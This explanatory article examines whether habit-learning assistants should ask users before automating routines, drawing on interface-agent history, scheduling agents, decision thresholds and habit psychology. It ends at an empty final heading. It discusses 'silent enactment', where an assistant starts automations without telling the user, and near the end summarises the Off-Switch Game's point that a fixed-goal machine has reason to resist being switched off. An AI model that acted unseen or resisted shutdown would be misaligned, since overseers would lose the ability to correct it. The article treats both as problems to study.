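# Should Assistants That Learn User Habits Ask Before Automating Them?

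## What it means for an assistant to automate a habit

A habit-learning assistant is software that records what a person does with a phone, a computer or the devices in a home, finds actions that recur in similar circumstances, and can then perform those actions itself. Each recurring action is called a routine. An automation is a standing rule that has the assistant perform a routine whenever a certain condition holds, so the person no longer has to request it. Learning thermostats do this with temperatures, and a newer family of agents could do it with almost any app on a phone.

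Once an assistant has found a routine, it can describe the automation and wait for the user's approval, or it can start without asking. Interface designers have argued about this choice since about 1990, partly because the right answer depends on the routine.

Two habits may look equally regular in an assistant's records, but mistakes in automating them can have very different consequences. If an assistant takes over turning someone's heating down at 22:30 on weekdays, it affects one household. If it gets an evening wrong, the person turns the heating back up and has lost half an hour of warmth. If it takes over emailing a weekly report to a client, the email reaches another person and nobody can recall it. A report with last week's figures may lead to an awkward phone call or lose the sender the contract.

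### From action log to automation

*Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that works from a log of the user's past actions. Each entry records a goal, the app, the setting (such as at home or on a commute), the time, and the sequence of screens with the action the person took on each. The agent groups entries with similar goals, checks how well each group fits the present hour and setting, and suggests a routine only when the fit is good enough. In the paper's example, a history of ordering coffee at home at 8 a.m. is relevant to coffee at any time of day, but it gives no reason to offer one during the evening commute.

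The result is a likely intention, which Zhang and colleagues pass to the language model as a basis for a suggestion, "not as authorization to execute the task". To automate the habit, the assistant has to write a rule, which involves decisions that the log doesn't settle. Suppose the person turned the heating down between 22:15 and 22:45 on 17 of the last 20 weekdays. The rule might take effect at 22:30, when the living-room lights go off, or when the person's phone starts charging by the bed. All three may fit the log, but they would lower the heating at different times on the first night the person stays up late.

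People also have fewer clear routines than one might expect. *PersonalAlign* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two months of Android records from 91 people, annotated the last fifth of each person's record, and found an average of three to five routine interactions per person. Some people had no clear routine. Sign-ins made up 14.6% of the routine interactions in the resulting test set, and setting alarms, checking the weather and tracking workouts made up about 9% each. None of these is much like emailing a client, so results from such data apply mainly to low-stakes habits.

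A routine is also not the same as a preference. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant whose model is explicitly instructed not to treat a recurring application or task as a preference. This caution is sensible because two months of late-night food orders do not mean the user wants a standing order.

### One action, or a rule that repeats it

Creating a rule that lowers the heating every weekday is different from lowering it tonight, even though the thermostat receives the same command, because the rule extends a guess about one evening to about 260 evenings a year. Some of those evenings will be unlike any in the log, such as when a guest is staying, someone has the flu, or the house is empty for a holiday and the heating should have gone down hours earlier.

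Automating a habit also changes what the person pays attention to. Someone who sends a weekly client report by hand will usually glance over it, or at least remember that the client asked for a new format. Once a rule sends the report, the person no longer makes that check, because the rule was meant to save them the effort. So agreeing to send this week's report is weak evidence that they would agree to have every report sent automatically. For the client report, a sensible compromise is a standing rule that drafts the email every week and leaves the person to send it.

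The distinction also affects how much of a burden asking is. A person may be glad to let an assistant control the heating permanently but still resent being asked about it every evening. An assistant that asks about the rule instead has to ask only once.

### Five possible responses

An assistant that has found a routine can respond in five ways. They differ most in what the assistant does when the user does not reply, which matters because busy people leave many messages unanswered.

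| Response | What the assistant does | If the user stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Leaves the action to the user | The user goes on doing it by hand |
| Propose | Describes a possible automation and starts it only after a yes | The automation never starts |
| Announce and act unless stopped | Tells the user what it will do and when, then does it unless the user objects in time | The automation starts |
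| Act and report | Starts the automation, then tells the user and offers to undo it | The automation continues |
| Silent enactment | Starts the automation without asking or telling | The automation continues, and the user may not know that it exists |

Announcing works well enough for the heating, since a person who misses the message will notice the temperature. For the client report, a message at 16:00 that the email will go out at 17:00 helps only if the sender reads it within the hour. Act and report works even less well for the report, because the assistant can offer to undo the rule only after the client has the email.

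Silent enactment dates back to at least 1989, when Barbara Lerner described Lantern, a system that customised a program's interface without the user's consent and abandoned a customisation if it detected the user undoing its effects. In *Eager*, Cypher (1991) called the approach radical but shared its aim of bothering the user as little as possible.

### Permission to observe and permission to act

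An assistant has to watch a user to learn a habit, but permission to watch doesn't imply permission to act. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into its software. The assistant starts in an observe mode, in which it can read information but change nothing, and it ends each turn by either waiting or sending the user a proposal. If the user accepts, an execute mode takes over with full access to every app in the scenario. If the user declines, the assistant goes back to observing without starting execute mode.

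Nathani and colleagues tested seven language models on 143 scenarios, with another language model playing the user. The simulated user accepted 78.2% of the proposals from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 17.6% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model. With Qwen 3 4B, another small model, the simulated user accepted 63.7% of proposals, but the assistant achieved the user's goal in only 18.5% of runs. Nathani and colleagues attribute this more to poor execution than to bad guesses. Stronger models have come out since, but a user who accepts a proposal still approves a description of the work before the assistant does it. Each acceptance in this study also covers only one plan, after which the assistant returns to read-only observation, so the acceptance rates do not show how people would answer a request for a standing rule.

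Even read-only access is a lot to grant an assistant. In the simulation, the user sees a shortened notification while the assistant receives the full text. Nathani and colleagues argue that the observing model should run on the user's device so the data doesn't have to go to outside servers.

A user can also permit an assistant to act without permitting it to watch, since ready-made rules, such as the bedtime and sunset automations that Kerns (2026) describes in *Google Home throws smart home newbies a bone with 'suggested automations'*, need no record of the user's habits. In some designs, though, the assistant acts directly on what it learns from watching. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) describes a family of methods that learn from past behaviour what a person tends to do next. The robot then performs the predicted action, without separately inferring what the person is trying to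 achieve. A designer who wants such a robot to ask first has to add that step.

### Eager and the debate over delegation

Cypher's program, Eager, ran in the background of HyperCard, an Apple program in which people kept information on stacks of electronic cards. Eager compared each new action with earlier ones. When it found two that were similar, it treated the later one as the start of a second round of a loop, and if the following actions also matched, it displayed an icon. It then turned green the button, menu item or text it predicted the user would choose next. This was in effect an offer to automate the task, which a user who had seen enough correct predictions could accept by clicking the icon. Eager then wrote a short program and finished the task.

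Cypher gave seven people three repetitive tasks and told them nothing about Eager. Three clicked the icon as soon as it appeared, without following the green highlighting. Three did several more steps by hand before clicking, and one never clicked. People performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager found the pattern in all 17. Even so, Cypher's most striking finding was that all the subjects were uncomfortable with giving up control when Eager took over. In response, he made mistakes easy to reverse by having Eager save a copy of any stack before modifying it, and he added a mode that asked for confirmation before each step. The study covered only seven people's first encounter with Eager, so it can't show which change people would prefer after a month. Cypher planned a field study of regular use.

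Eager handled only tasks that the user was in the middle of. It could not automate repetitions spread over time, such as inserting the date in every new letter, which are the ones that need a standing rule. Even within a task, the highlighting showed the next step but not where the steps would end. Cypher imagined a user who expects the program to delete the documents in one folder and then watches it delete documents across the whole disk. A heating rule has a milder form of the same problem, because a correct demonstration on Tuesday does not show the user what the rule will do in July.

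By 1997, Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory had debated the question publicly at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect of each action at once and can reverse it. He argued that people who can predict a system feel in control of it, and that only then will they take responsibility for what they do with it. Asked about cockpits and medical systems, he replied that operators who are unsure what an automatic system will do tend to switch it off, sometimes in an emergency where it might have helped.

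Maes thought this style of interface was reaching its limits. Networks changed by the hour, most new users had no training, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that past a certain load, people have to delegate, and said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. Kasbah, one of her group's agents, sold second-hand goods within limits the owner chose, such as asking $12 for a CD, going no lower than $9, and taking up to two months. In a 1994 article excerpted in *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University lecture notes, Maes had already divided the problem into competence, or how an agent learns when and how to help, and trust, or how a user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it.

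Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes described an agent as someone who looks over the user's shoulder, notices habits and offers to automate some tasks, and she insisted that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman accepted hidden adaptation like that inside a car engine, as long as the driver can still predict what the pedal does. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on, his involving professional users and orderly data, and hers untrained users and the early web. She also said that she had kept to applications where errors do little harm, so her side of the debate never really addressed the client report. Two years later, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz responded to both camps with LookOut, a scheduling system that combined automation with direct control.

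### The case for asking and the case for acting

The best argument for asking is that a log can record what a user did but miss the judgement behind it. It may show that a report went out every week, but not that the sender first checked the totals or waited for a colleague to confirm them. A rule that copies only the action leaves out those checks. Assistants also misjudge when to act. Lyu and colleagues gave six models 100 situations in which the user needed no help, and four of the six made a suggestion in at least 94 of them. Eight months later, Zhang and colleagues raised average precision on the same data to 84%, but about one suggestion in six still came when no routine was due. More than two thirds of their test situations called for a suggestion, which made the test easier than ordinary life, where far fewer do. A mistaken suggestion briefly annoys the user, but an assistant that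 acts without asking could email a client when nobody had decided to. Asking once about a rule that will run 50 times a year takes little effort, and it preserves the user's responsibility, which Shneiderman cared about most, because a person who approved the rule can fairly answer for what it does.

The case for acting without asking is that questions make work for the person the assistant is meant to relieve. Maes's overloaded user gains little from software that turns every habit into a question, and may not consider the answer carefully anyway. Mackay, who studied customisable software at MIT, found that most people do not carefully evaluate their options and choose the best. An assistant that waits for approval will therefore leave many people without automations they would have liked. Some of the approvals it does get will probably be careless, judging by the three people who clicked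 on Eager without checking its predictions. A trial can be more informative than a question because the person judges the automation itself instead of a description of it. They feel the cooler house that same evening and can reverse the change with one touch if they dislike it. This argument is hard to answer for tasks where a mistake does little harm and the user will notice it, which include the heating but not the client report.

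## How an assistant infers a routine from past actions

To infer a routine, an assistant has to record what the user did and in what circumstances, find past cases that resemble the present one, predict an action from them, and estimate how much to rely on the prediction. Current agents leave parts of this to language models, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. An early program from Maes's group at MIT did all of it with arithmetic that a person can check by hand.

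### Predicting the answer to an invitation

*A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a program that learned how one person responds to meeting invitations. Whenever the user accepted, declined or rescheduled a meeting, the program stored that action with 32 details of the situation, covering the meeting itself, anything it clashed with, and the user's schedule for that day and week. For each new invitation, it calculated a distance to every stored case based on how much their details differed, giving more weight to details that had been associated with particular answers in the past. If a user nearly always accepted the director's invitations, for example, the sender would count heavily in the comparison.

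The program then looked only at the five nearest cases. Each one gave its action a score of 1 divided by its distance, and the program predicted the action with the highest total. Suppose the director calls a meeting for Thursday afternoon and the five nearest cases, with invented numbers, look like this:

| What the user did | Distance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 2 | 0.50 |
| Accepted | 4 | 0.25 |
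| Accepted | 5 | 0.20 |
| Declined | 6 | 0.17 |
| Asked for another time | 14 | 0.07 |

Accepting has a total of 0.95, so the program predicts that the user will accept. It then calculates its confidence:

confidence = (1 − (a/A) ÷ (b/B)) × (A + B)/5

Here *a* is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and *b* is the distance to the nearest case with any other action. *A* is the number of cases among the five with the predicted action, and *B* is the number with other actions. Both counts leave out any case more than 12 away. In the example, *a* = 2, *A* = 3, *b* = 6 and *B* = 1. The part in the outer brackets is 1 − (2/3 ÷ 6), or 0.89. One of the five cases was too distant to count, so this is multiplied by 4/5 to give a confidence of 0.71.

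If the invitation that the user declined had been at distance 2 instead of 6, the program would still predict a yes, but its confidence would drop to 0.53. When *a/A* is larger than *b/B*, the result is negative and the program sets the confidence to zero. (Both papers on the scheduler print this inequality the wrong way round.)

This confidence is not a probability. In both versions of the example, the user had accepted three of the four comparable invitations, yet the confidence is 0.71 in one and 0.53 in the other. A program that acts only above 0.8 will therefore not necessarily be right 80% of the time. Kozierok and Maes planned to graph earlier predictions, right and wrong, so that users could see how often the program had been right at a given confidence.

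The user needs that graph to set two thresholds, which Maes and Kozierok called "tell-me" and "do-it" in *Learning Interface Agents*. When the program's confidence is above the tell-me threshold, it shows its suggestion. Above the higher do-it threshold, it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can open at any time. Each kind of action has its own thresholds, so a user could let the program accept invitations at 0.7 but require 0.95 before it cancels anything. The user could also add conditions, such as letting the program act alone only on meetings that are still some time away.

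The scheduler works from individual past cases and never turns them into a rule. It tends to assign low confidence to an invitation unlike any earlier one, which leaves the decision to the user. A rule that lowers the heating at 22:30 has no such safeguard, but a user can read it and know what will happen tonight. The scheduler can only show afterwards which past cases led to its choice, and Shneiderman would have objected to that.

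### The test on simulated users

Kozierok and Maes tested the scheduler on a made-up group of a professor, her director and six students, most of them based on real people. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, invented several months of meeting requests, and worked out how each person would answer. Seven agents then predicted the answers. Their first five predictions were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer, and almost all of the remaining errors were low-confidence predictions. One agent's task was easier because its user disliked fixed weekly meetings and so received many similar requests one at a time.

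Real people are less consistent, so Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to take longer to learn their habits. They also considered this kind of learning worthwhile only if people repeat their actions and their routines differ from one person to another. If everyone follows the same routine, a developer can build it in, as with the ready-made bedtime automations in Google Home.

In the simulation, what people did also always matched what they wanted, because the researchers derived every answer from preferences they had assigned. An assistant watching a real user has a harder task, because it can't assume that the user's actions match their preferences.

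### How little a short record proves

Suppose someone has turned the heating down at about 22:30 on each of the last five weekdays. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance that they will do it again on the next one. It assumes that the person does this at some fixed but unknown rate, that every rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely before any evenings were observed, and that one evening does not influence the next. If the person has done it on *s* of *n* evenings, the probability that they will do it on the next is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Five out of five gives 6/7, or about 0.86.

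That may be enough for a suggestion tonight, but a standing rule has to be right on many nights. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the person would turn the heating down on all the next 20 weekdays is 6/26, or 23%, so a rule created after one consistent week would probably be wrong at least once in the next four weeks.

A longer record can produce a lower estimate and still be better evidence. The person who turned the heating down on 17 of 20 weekdays gets 18/22, or about 0.82, while five out of five gives 6/7, or about 0.86. But there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below 0.61 after five out of five, and a 5% chance that it is below 0.67 after 17 out of 20. An assistant that compares only the estimates would trust the shorter record more.

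Laplace's rule also requires the number of chances the user had to act, and a log of actions does not show the chances they passed up. *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, which measures how habitual behaviours are, treats regularity in situations where the action is possible as the most basic property of a habit. By this standard, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the lights whenever one leaves a room. If an assistant has seen someone send five client reports, it still has to work out in how many weeks a report was due. If there were nine such weeks rather than five, the estimated probability of a report in the next one falls from 6/7 (0.86) to 6/11 (0.55).

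### Routines in language-model agents

The scheduler could compare only details that its programmers had listed in advance. Newer agents use language models to compare descriptions of what a person was trying to do, so they can recognise a repeated goal even when the wording differs. HIM-Agent, which Lyu and colleagues built for phones, merges similar records into groups every day, using both the stated goal and the sequence of taps. A group counts as a routine if its records recur often, resemble one another, and cluster around the same hours and settings. HIM-Agent then uses a language model to decide whether to suggest anything, based on each routine's typical goal, time and setting.

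HIM-Agent's routines reduced unneeded suggestions, but not enough. When GPT-5.1 received only a user's recent records, it made suggestions in 62 of the 100 situations that called for none. With the routines, it did so in 49, and it caught slightly more of the situations in which a routine was due, 81% instead of 79%. Much of the benefit came from discarding weak patterns. When Lyu and colleagues gave the model every group, including those that didn't qualify as routines, the false alarm rate rose to nearly 70%, higher than with the unsorted recent records.

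Zhang and colleagues moved most of the decision from the language model to a counting rule. For a routine to qualify, the log must contain at least 12 occurrences, four of them in the present setting. The rule also weights each occurrence in that setting by how close it was to the current time of day: 1 for an exact match, 0.61 for an hour off and 0.14 for two hours off. The weights must total at least 0.25, a lenient requirement that a single occurrence within about an hour and 40 minutes can meet. With the same small language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, false alarms fell from 71% under HIM-Agent to 36% under the counting rule, but the share of due routines that the agent caught fell from 88% to 80%.

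The setting mattered more than the time of day. When the rule was tested on its own, ignoring the time of day raised false alarms from 37% to 46%, and ignoring the setting raised them to 62%. Requiring more evidence left the assistant with fewer routines. With a minimum of 12 occurrences, 28% of the test situations had no qualifying routine, and with a minimum of 24, 73% had none. Few phone habits recur that often in the two months of records, so a very cautious assistant would have few routines to offer.

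The counting rule ignores the occasions when the user did nothing, a weakness that more data alone would not fix. It ranks routines by how closely their past occurrences match the present hour and setting. If a user ordered coffee 12 times in 60 days, always at home at 8 a.m., the coffee routine would get the highest possible score at that hour. But if the user was at home every morning, they ordered no coffee on four mornings out of five, and Laplace's rule puts the chance of an order tomorrow at 13/62, or 21%. The counting rule doesn't measure how often the user orders coffee when at home at 8 a.m., which is what the assistant should predict. This may account for some of the remaining false alarms.

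### Choosing the moment without a language model

Using a language model to decide when to offer help can be expensive. One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds by default, so it makes 240 calls an hour, including those that lead to no offer of help. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a much smaller model that works on a graph of the user's activity. The graph links each event to the files, apps and web pages involved and to the events just before and after it. If someone returns to the same script four times in an hour, the graph connects all four visits through that script, whereas a language model has to make the connection from separate descriptions. The small model estimates the probability that the user wants help now and ranks the items the help should be about.

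Liu and colleagues measured how often each model scored a moment that called for help above one that didn't. Random guessing would get 50%. The graph model reached 73.8% and the best language model 66.8%. On a laptop, the graph model took 14 milliseconds per event, compared with 162 for the language model. However, the language models tested had only 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how a leading language model would perform.

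In another test, larger language models first decided on their own when to speak and then worked with the graph model. The graph model raised the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed opportunities, for all 14 language models. The average gain was 16.7 points, but GPT-5.4 gained only 3.1. Timing accounted for a small part of the improvement, and knowing what the person was working on helped more. When Liu and colleagues kept the ranked items but asked for a suggestion at every event, the average score fell by 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points.

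The graph model was also better at ranking moments than at estimating probabilities. Its scores differed from the actual frequencies by about 0.33 on average, compared with 0.20 for a simple logistic regression. That error is acceptable if an assistant only has to pick the best moment for a suggestion, but not if it may act without asking whenever its confidence passes a fixed threshold. The benchmark was also about work in progress at a computer, so a model that does well on it may still be poor at recognising a weekly habit.

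### Habits and preferences

An assistant can predict an action correctly without knowing whether the user wants it. The phone benchmark that both Lyu's and Zhang's groups used cannot distinguish predictable actions from wanted ones. To create it, Lyu and colleagues asked student annotators to label an action in other people's records as a routine if it had recurred so often, in nearly identical form, that an agent could infer it from the time and setting. These labels reflect how predictable an action was, so an agent could get a perfect score and still offer actions the phone's owner doesn't want.

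*A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* (Wood and Neal, 2007) describes a habit as a learned link between a context and a response. Once the link has formed, the context can trigger the response without any goal. A person may begin buying a newspaper with their morning coffee to follow the news or pass the time. After enough mornings, seeing the barista is enough to prompt the purchase. In diary studies cited in the paper, about 45% of the behaviours people listed were ones they repeated in the same place almost every day. An assistant looking for routines would find this kind of pattern whether or not the original reason still applied.

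*Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021) opens with a professor who walks to the entrance he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. A phone that had learned his route would correctly predict this and direct him to the closed entrance. The paper also reports that people with a strong habit of taking the bus kept taking it however they framed their intentions, for example as getting to school or as reducing their carbon footprint.

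Other psychologists hold that all action serves some goal, and that the professor was following a leftover goal of using the old entrance. Wood and colleagues object that nobody could disprove this, because a defender can always suggest another goal. The dispute matters less to the designer of an assistant, because on either view the professor would not want anyone to act on a record of his past actions.

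It is less clear how often people's habits conflict with what they want. In *What is habit and how can it be used*, Gardner (2024) points out that laboratory animals often keep up habits that no longer serve them, but that researchers have not reliably reproduced this in people in everyday settings. For *How habitual is everyday life?*, Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025) asked 105 people in the UK and Australia what they were doing, six times a day for a week. Habit triggered 65% of the behaviours, and 76% matched the person's intentions, so at most 24% were both habitual and unintended. An assistant that treats a routine as a sign of what the person wants will therefore usually be right, but the log doesn't show which routines are the exceptions.

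An assistant also can't fully rely on people's explanations of their actions. *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits* studied helping behaviour and coffee drinking. Participants tended to attribute what they did to moods and other inner states, even though habit strength predicted their actions at least as well as those states did. Someone may sincerely say they order coffee because they are tired, when they would have ordered it anyway.

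Collecting more data about a user's actions does not show whether the user wants to keep a habit. Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed preference, and AI researchers have methods for finding goals that would explain a person's behaviour. Both approaches need an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. If someone orders a takeaway at 23:00 every night, the log fits both a person who enjoys late dinners and one who keeps failing to give them up. Another month of orders makes the next one easier to predict, but it does not show which explanation is right, because both predict the same orders.

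Unwanted habits are common enough to matter. *Do habits always override intentions?* found that both habits and intentions predicted how much people snacked. At least some participants seemed to have a habit of snacking and an intention to avoid it, and the study suggests that they sometimes resisted. A standing order for snacks would take away those chances to resist. Deciding to stop may not quickly change the behavior an assistant records, since according to *Habits, Goals, and Effective Behavior Change*, a change of intention has limited impact on the memory behind a habit. The assistant would then keep collecting evidence for a routine the person had already decided to drop. Even proposing the usual order could do harm, because a nightly notification may itself become a cue to eat.

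A person who repeats an action may be deciding to do it each time. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* notes that the person may be acting consciously, but under the same conditions as before. A log looks the same whether a user sends the client report every Friday out of habit or because they decide each week that it is ready.

An assistant may mistake a temporary change for a new routine, for instance when someone is ill and keeps the house warm for a week. Early owners of the Nest learning thermostat complained that it learned from one-off adjustments. Kozierok and Maes wanted to let users mark parts of their recent behaviour as a poor guide to the future, because university timetables change so often. They also planned for their scheduler to delete its oldest cases as its memory filled up. Deleting old cases helps an assistant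 keep up with changing habits, but it may also remove useful records, since last December's heating settings may be the best guide to this December's.

The assistant may also apply a real routine on an unusual day, such as when a guest is staying. If the log doesn't record guests, the assistant's confidence will be as high as usual, and more repetitions of the routine would raise it further.

Finally, people want to do some things themselves. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent suggested identifying a plant at 15:37, and the user then did so. Someone who regularly looks up plants probably enjoys it and would gain nothing from an assistant that did it for them, though an offer to open the app could save a few taps. Similarly, part of the value of a weekly message to a grandparent is that the grandchild wrote it. Chores and pleasures can leave identical entries in a log, so the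 assistant has to learn the difference from the user. Kozierok and Maes let their users refuse to delegate a task, however well the program could predict it.

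## Calculating whether to act, ask or wait

Kozierok and Maes let each user choose how confident their scheduler had to be before it made a suggestion or acted alone. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, showed how to calculate such thresholds from what right and wrong actions are worth to the user. His program, LookOut, helped people make appointments in Microsoft Outlook. Whenever someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to see their calendar or schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether to help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the user to correct and save.

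### LookOut's two thresholds

The user either wants an appointment or doesn't, so each of LookOut's three options has two possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected utility of an option is:

*p* × (utility if the user wants it) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if the user doesn't)

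Here is an example with invented utilities:

| Option | User wants it | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 + 0.1*p* |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.6*p* |

A question is a small nuisance either way, so in hindsight asking is always the second-best of the three options. The best option at any *p* is the one with the highest expected utility. Doing nothing and asking have equal expected utility when 0.9 − 0.6*p* = 0.7 + 0.1*p*, at *p* = 0.29. Asking and acting are equal when 0.7 + 0.1*p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*, at *p* = 0.75. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.75, and act above 0.75. If it had no way to ask, it should act whenever *p* was above 0.53.

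Now suppose an unwanted action does real damage and has a utility of −2 instead of 0.1. The threshold for asking stays at 0.29, but the threshold for acting rises to 0.93. In general, the threshold for acting is:

*L*/(*L* + *G*)

Acting is better than asking when the probability that the user wants the action is above *L*/(*L* + *G*). *L* is how much worse acting is than asking when the user doesn't want the action, and *G* is how much better acting is when they do. In the first example, the threshold is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. *G* is usually small because acting only saves the user one question. If *L* is 99 times as large as *G*, the assistant needs 99% confidence to act.

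A short record of a habit can't support that much confidence. By Laplace's rule, an assistant must see someone send a weekly report 13 weeks in a row before its estimate passes 0.93, and 98 weeks in a row before it reaches 0.99. With the estimate of 0.82 from 20 weekdays of heating records, the assistant would act if the threshold were 0.75 but ask if it were 0.93.

The utilities also change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A larger screen lowers it, because an unwanted window covers less of the user's work. If the user is in a hurry, doing nothing when they want help does more harm, which also lowers the threshold. If every question lowered the user's utility by another 0.2 in the example, asking would never be the best choice, and LookOut should act when the probability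 is above 0.53 and otherwise do nothing.

When an assistant is unsure, it can also do only part of the task. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it displayed the likely week and let the user pick a time. An unneeded calendar view is less trouble than a wrong appointment, so showing the calendar requires less confidence. Similarly, an assistant can draft the client report and leave it unsent, since an unneeded draft is less trouble than a report sent by mistake.

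### From one action to a standing rule

Horvitz's equations cover one action at a time, but an automation commits the assistant to many. The calculation below extends the equations to a standing rule, using invented numbers for illustration.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user wants an action. Each wanted run saves 30 seconds, each unwanted run wastes two minutes, and asking a question takes 15 seconds. If the assistant creates a rule, it runs 100 times if the user wants it, or five times before the user discovers it and switches it off if they don't. Doing nothing counts as zero time saved.

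| Case | Value of acting, in minutes | Value of asking, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.20 |
| A standing rule | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 10 = 44 | 0.9 × 50 − 0.25 = 44.75 |
| The same rule, if the user ignores half of the proposals they would want | 44 | 0.45 × 50 − 0.25 = 22.25 |
| The same rule, if an unwanted run costs 200 minutes | 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55 | 44.75 |

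For a single action, asking takes half the time that a wanted run saves, so acting without asking is better. For a rule, one question covers 100 runs and adds almost no time to each, so asking is better, but only by three quarters of a minute.

That small advantage depends on the user replying. If they ignore more than about 2% of the proposals they would have wanted, acting is better, because they miss 50 minutes of savings when they ignore such a proposal and lose only ten minutes to an unwanted rule. If the assistant repeats the ignored proposals and the user answers half of them, the value of asking rises from 22 minutes to about 33.

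Acting does more harm than good when an unwanted run loses the user 200 minutes, as a mistaken email to a client easily could. Asking still saves 22.25 minutes on average even if the user ignores half of the proposals, because ignoring one loses them only the time the rule would have saved. With half of the proposals ignored, asking is better than acting if an unwanted run would lose the user more than about 45 minutes. An unwanted run would lose far less than that for the heating, and probably more for the client report.

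The calculation also shows the value of telling the user about a new rule. If the assistant reports the heating rule at once and the user switches it off after one unwanted run, acting is worth 44.8 minutes, slightly more than asking. If the assistant enacts the rule silently, the user might never find it. All 100 unwanted runs would then go ahead, and acting would be worth only 25 minutes.

The example makes two important simplifications. It uses 0.9 as the probability that the user wants the rule, but an assistant needs more evidence to reach that figure than to be 90% sure what the user wants tonight. It also assumes that the user wants the rule either every time or never. A rule that is right on 90 nights and wrong on ten saves the user 45 minutes and wastes 20. Asking once at the start doesn't prevent those ten errors, so the user needs an easy way to override the rule.

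### Waiting for more evidence

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that offer help unprompted, counts the chance to observe more and act later as part of the value of staying silent. By the same reasoning, a question has value as information only if some answer would change what the assistant believes, is allowed to do or would choose next.

In the heating example, suppose the assistant could learn for certain whether the user wanted the rule by waiting a week. It would miss five of the 100 wanted runs, so waiting would be worth 0.9 × 95 × 0.5, or 42.75 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for acting at once. If each unwanted run counted as a loss of 200 minutes, waiting would be far better than acting, at 42.75 minutes against −55. Asking would still be better than either, because an honest answer gives the assistant the same information and takes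 only a quarter of a minute. Waiting makes most sense when the user is too busy to answer or can't yet say whether the habit will last.

A user can also supply information by correcting the assistant after it acts. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a program that handles ambiguous requests and takes such corrections into account. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean and weights each by how well it fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how much each answer would improve its next action, and subtracts the user's effort in reading and replying. If the user can correct its work, it estimates the value of those corrections in the same way. It asks only when the estimated total value of asking is higher than that of acting.

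On a test of household cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of a simulated user's preferences, while a model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and needed about five times as many questions. However, REVOIR had been given examples of other users' preferences. Without those examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but with one eleventh of the questions.

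In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. With corrections allowed, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and its combined total of questions and corrections fell, while the other methods' totals rose. This supports acting first when a correction is easy. But a correction in this test replaced one piece of text with another before anyone had relied on it, so the result applies to the heating but not to the client report.

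### Why an uncertain machine gains by deferring

These calculations assume that an assistant which asks will respect the answer. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine has a reason to do so, though it deals with a more drastic problem than unwanted automations. A machine that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

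In their game, a robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to a person. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure what *U* is. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, and the person then allows the action or switches the robot off.

A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and stops it if *U* is negative. Waiting therefore yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting or switching off.

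With the heating rule, the robot gains 1 minute on average by waiting instead of acting. The rule is worth 50 minutes with probability 0.9 and −10 minutes with probability 0.1, so acting yields an average of 44 minutes. Waiting yields 45, because the person blocks the rule if they don't want it. (Asking came to 44.75 earlier because the question took a quarter of a minute, but in the game it takes no time.) If the robot is 99% sure, the gain from waiting shrinks to 0.1 minutes, and it reaches zero only when the robot is certain.

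The robot gains from waiting because the person knows something it doesn't and uses that knowledge to decide. If the person pressed the switch at random, waiting would be no better than the robot's own best choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent a machine's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is of little use.

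### When the person makes mistakes

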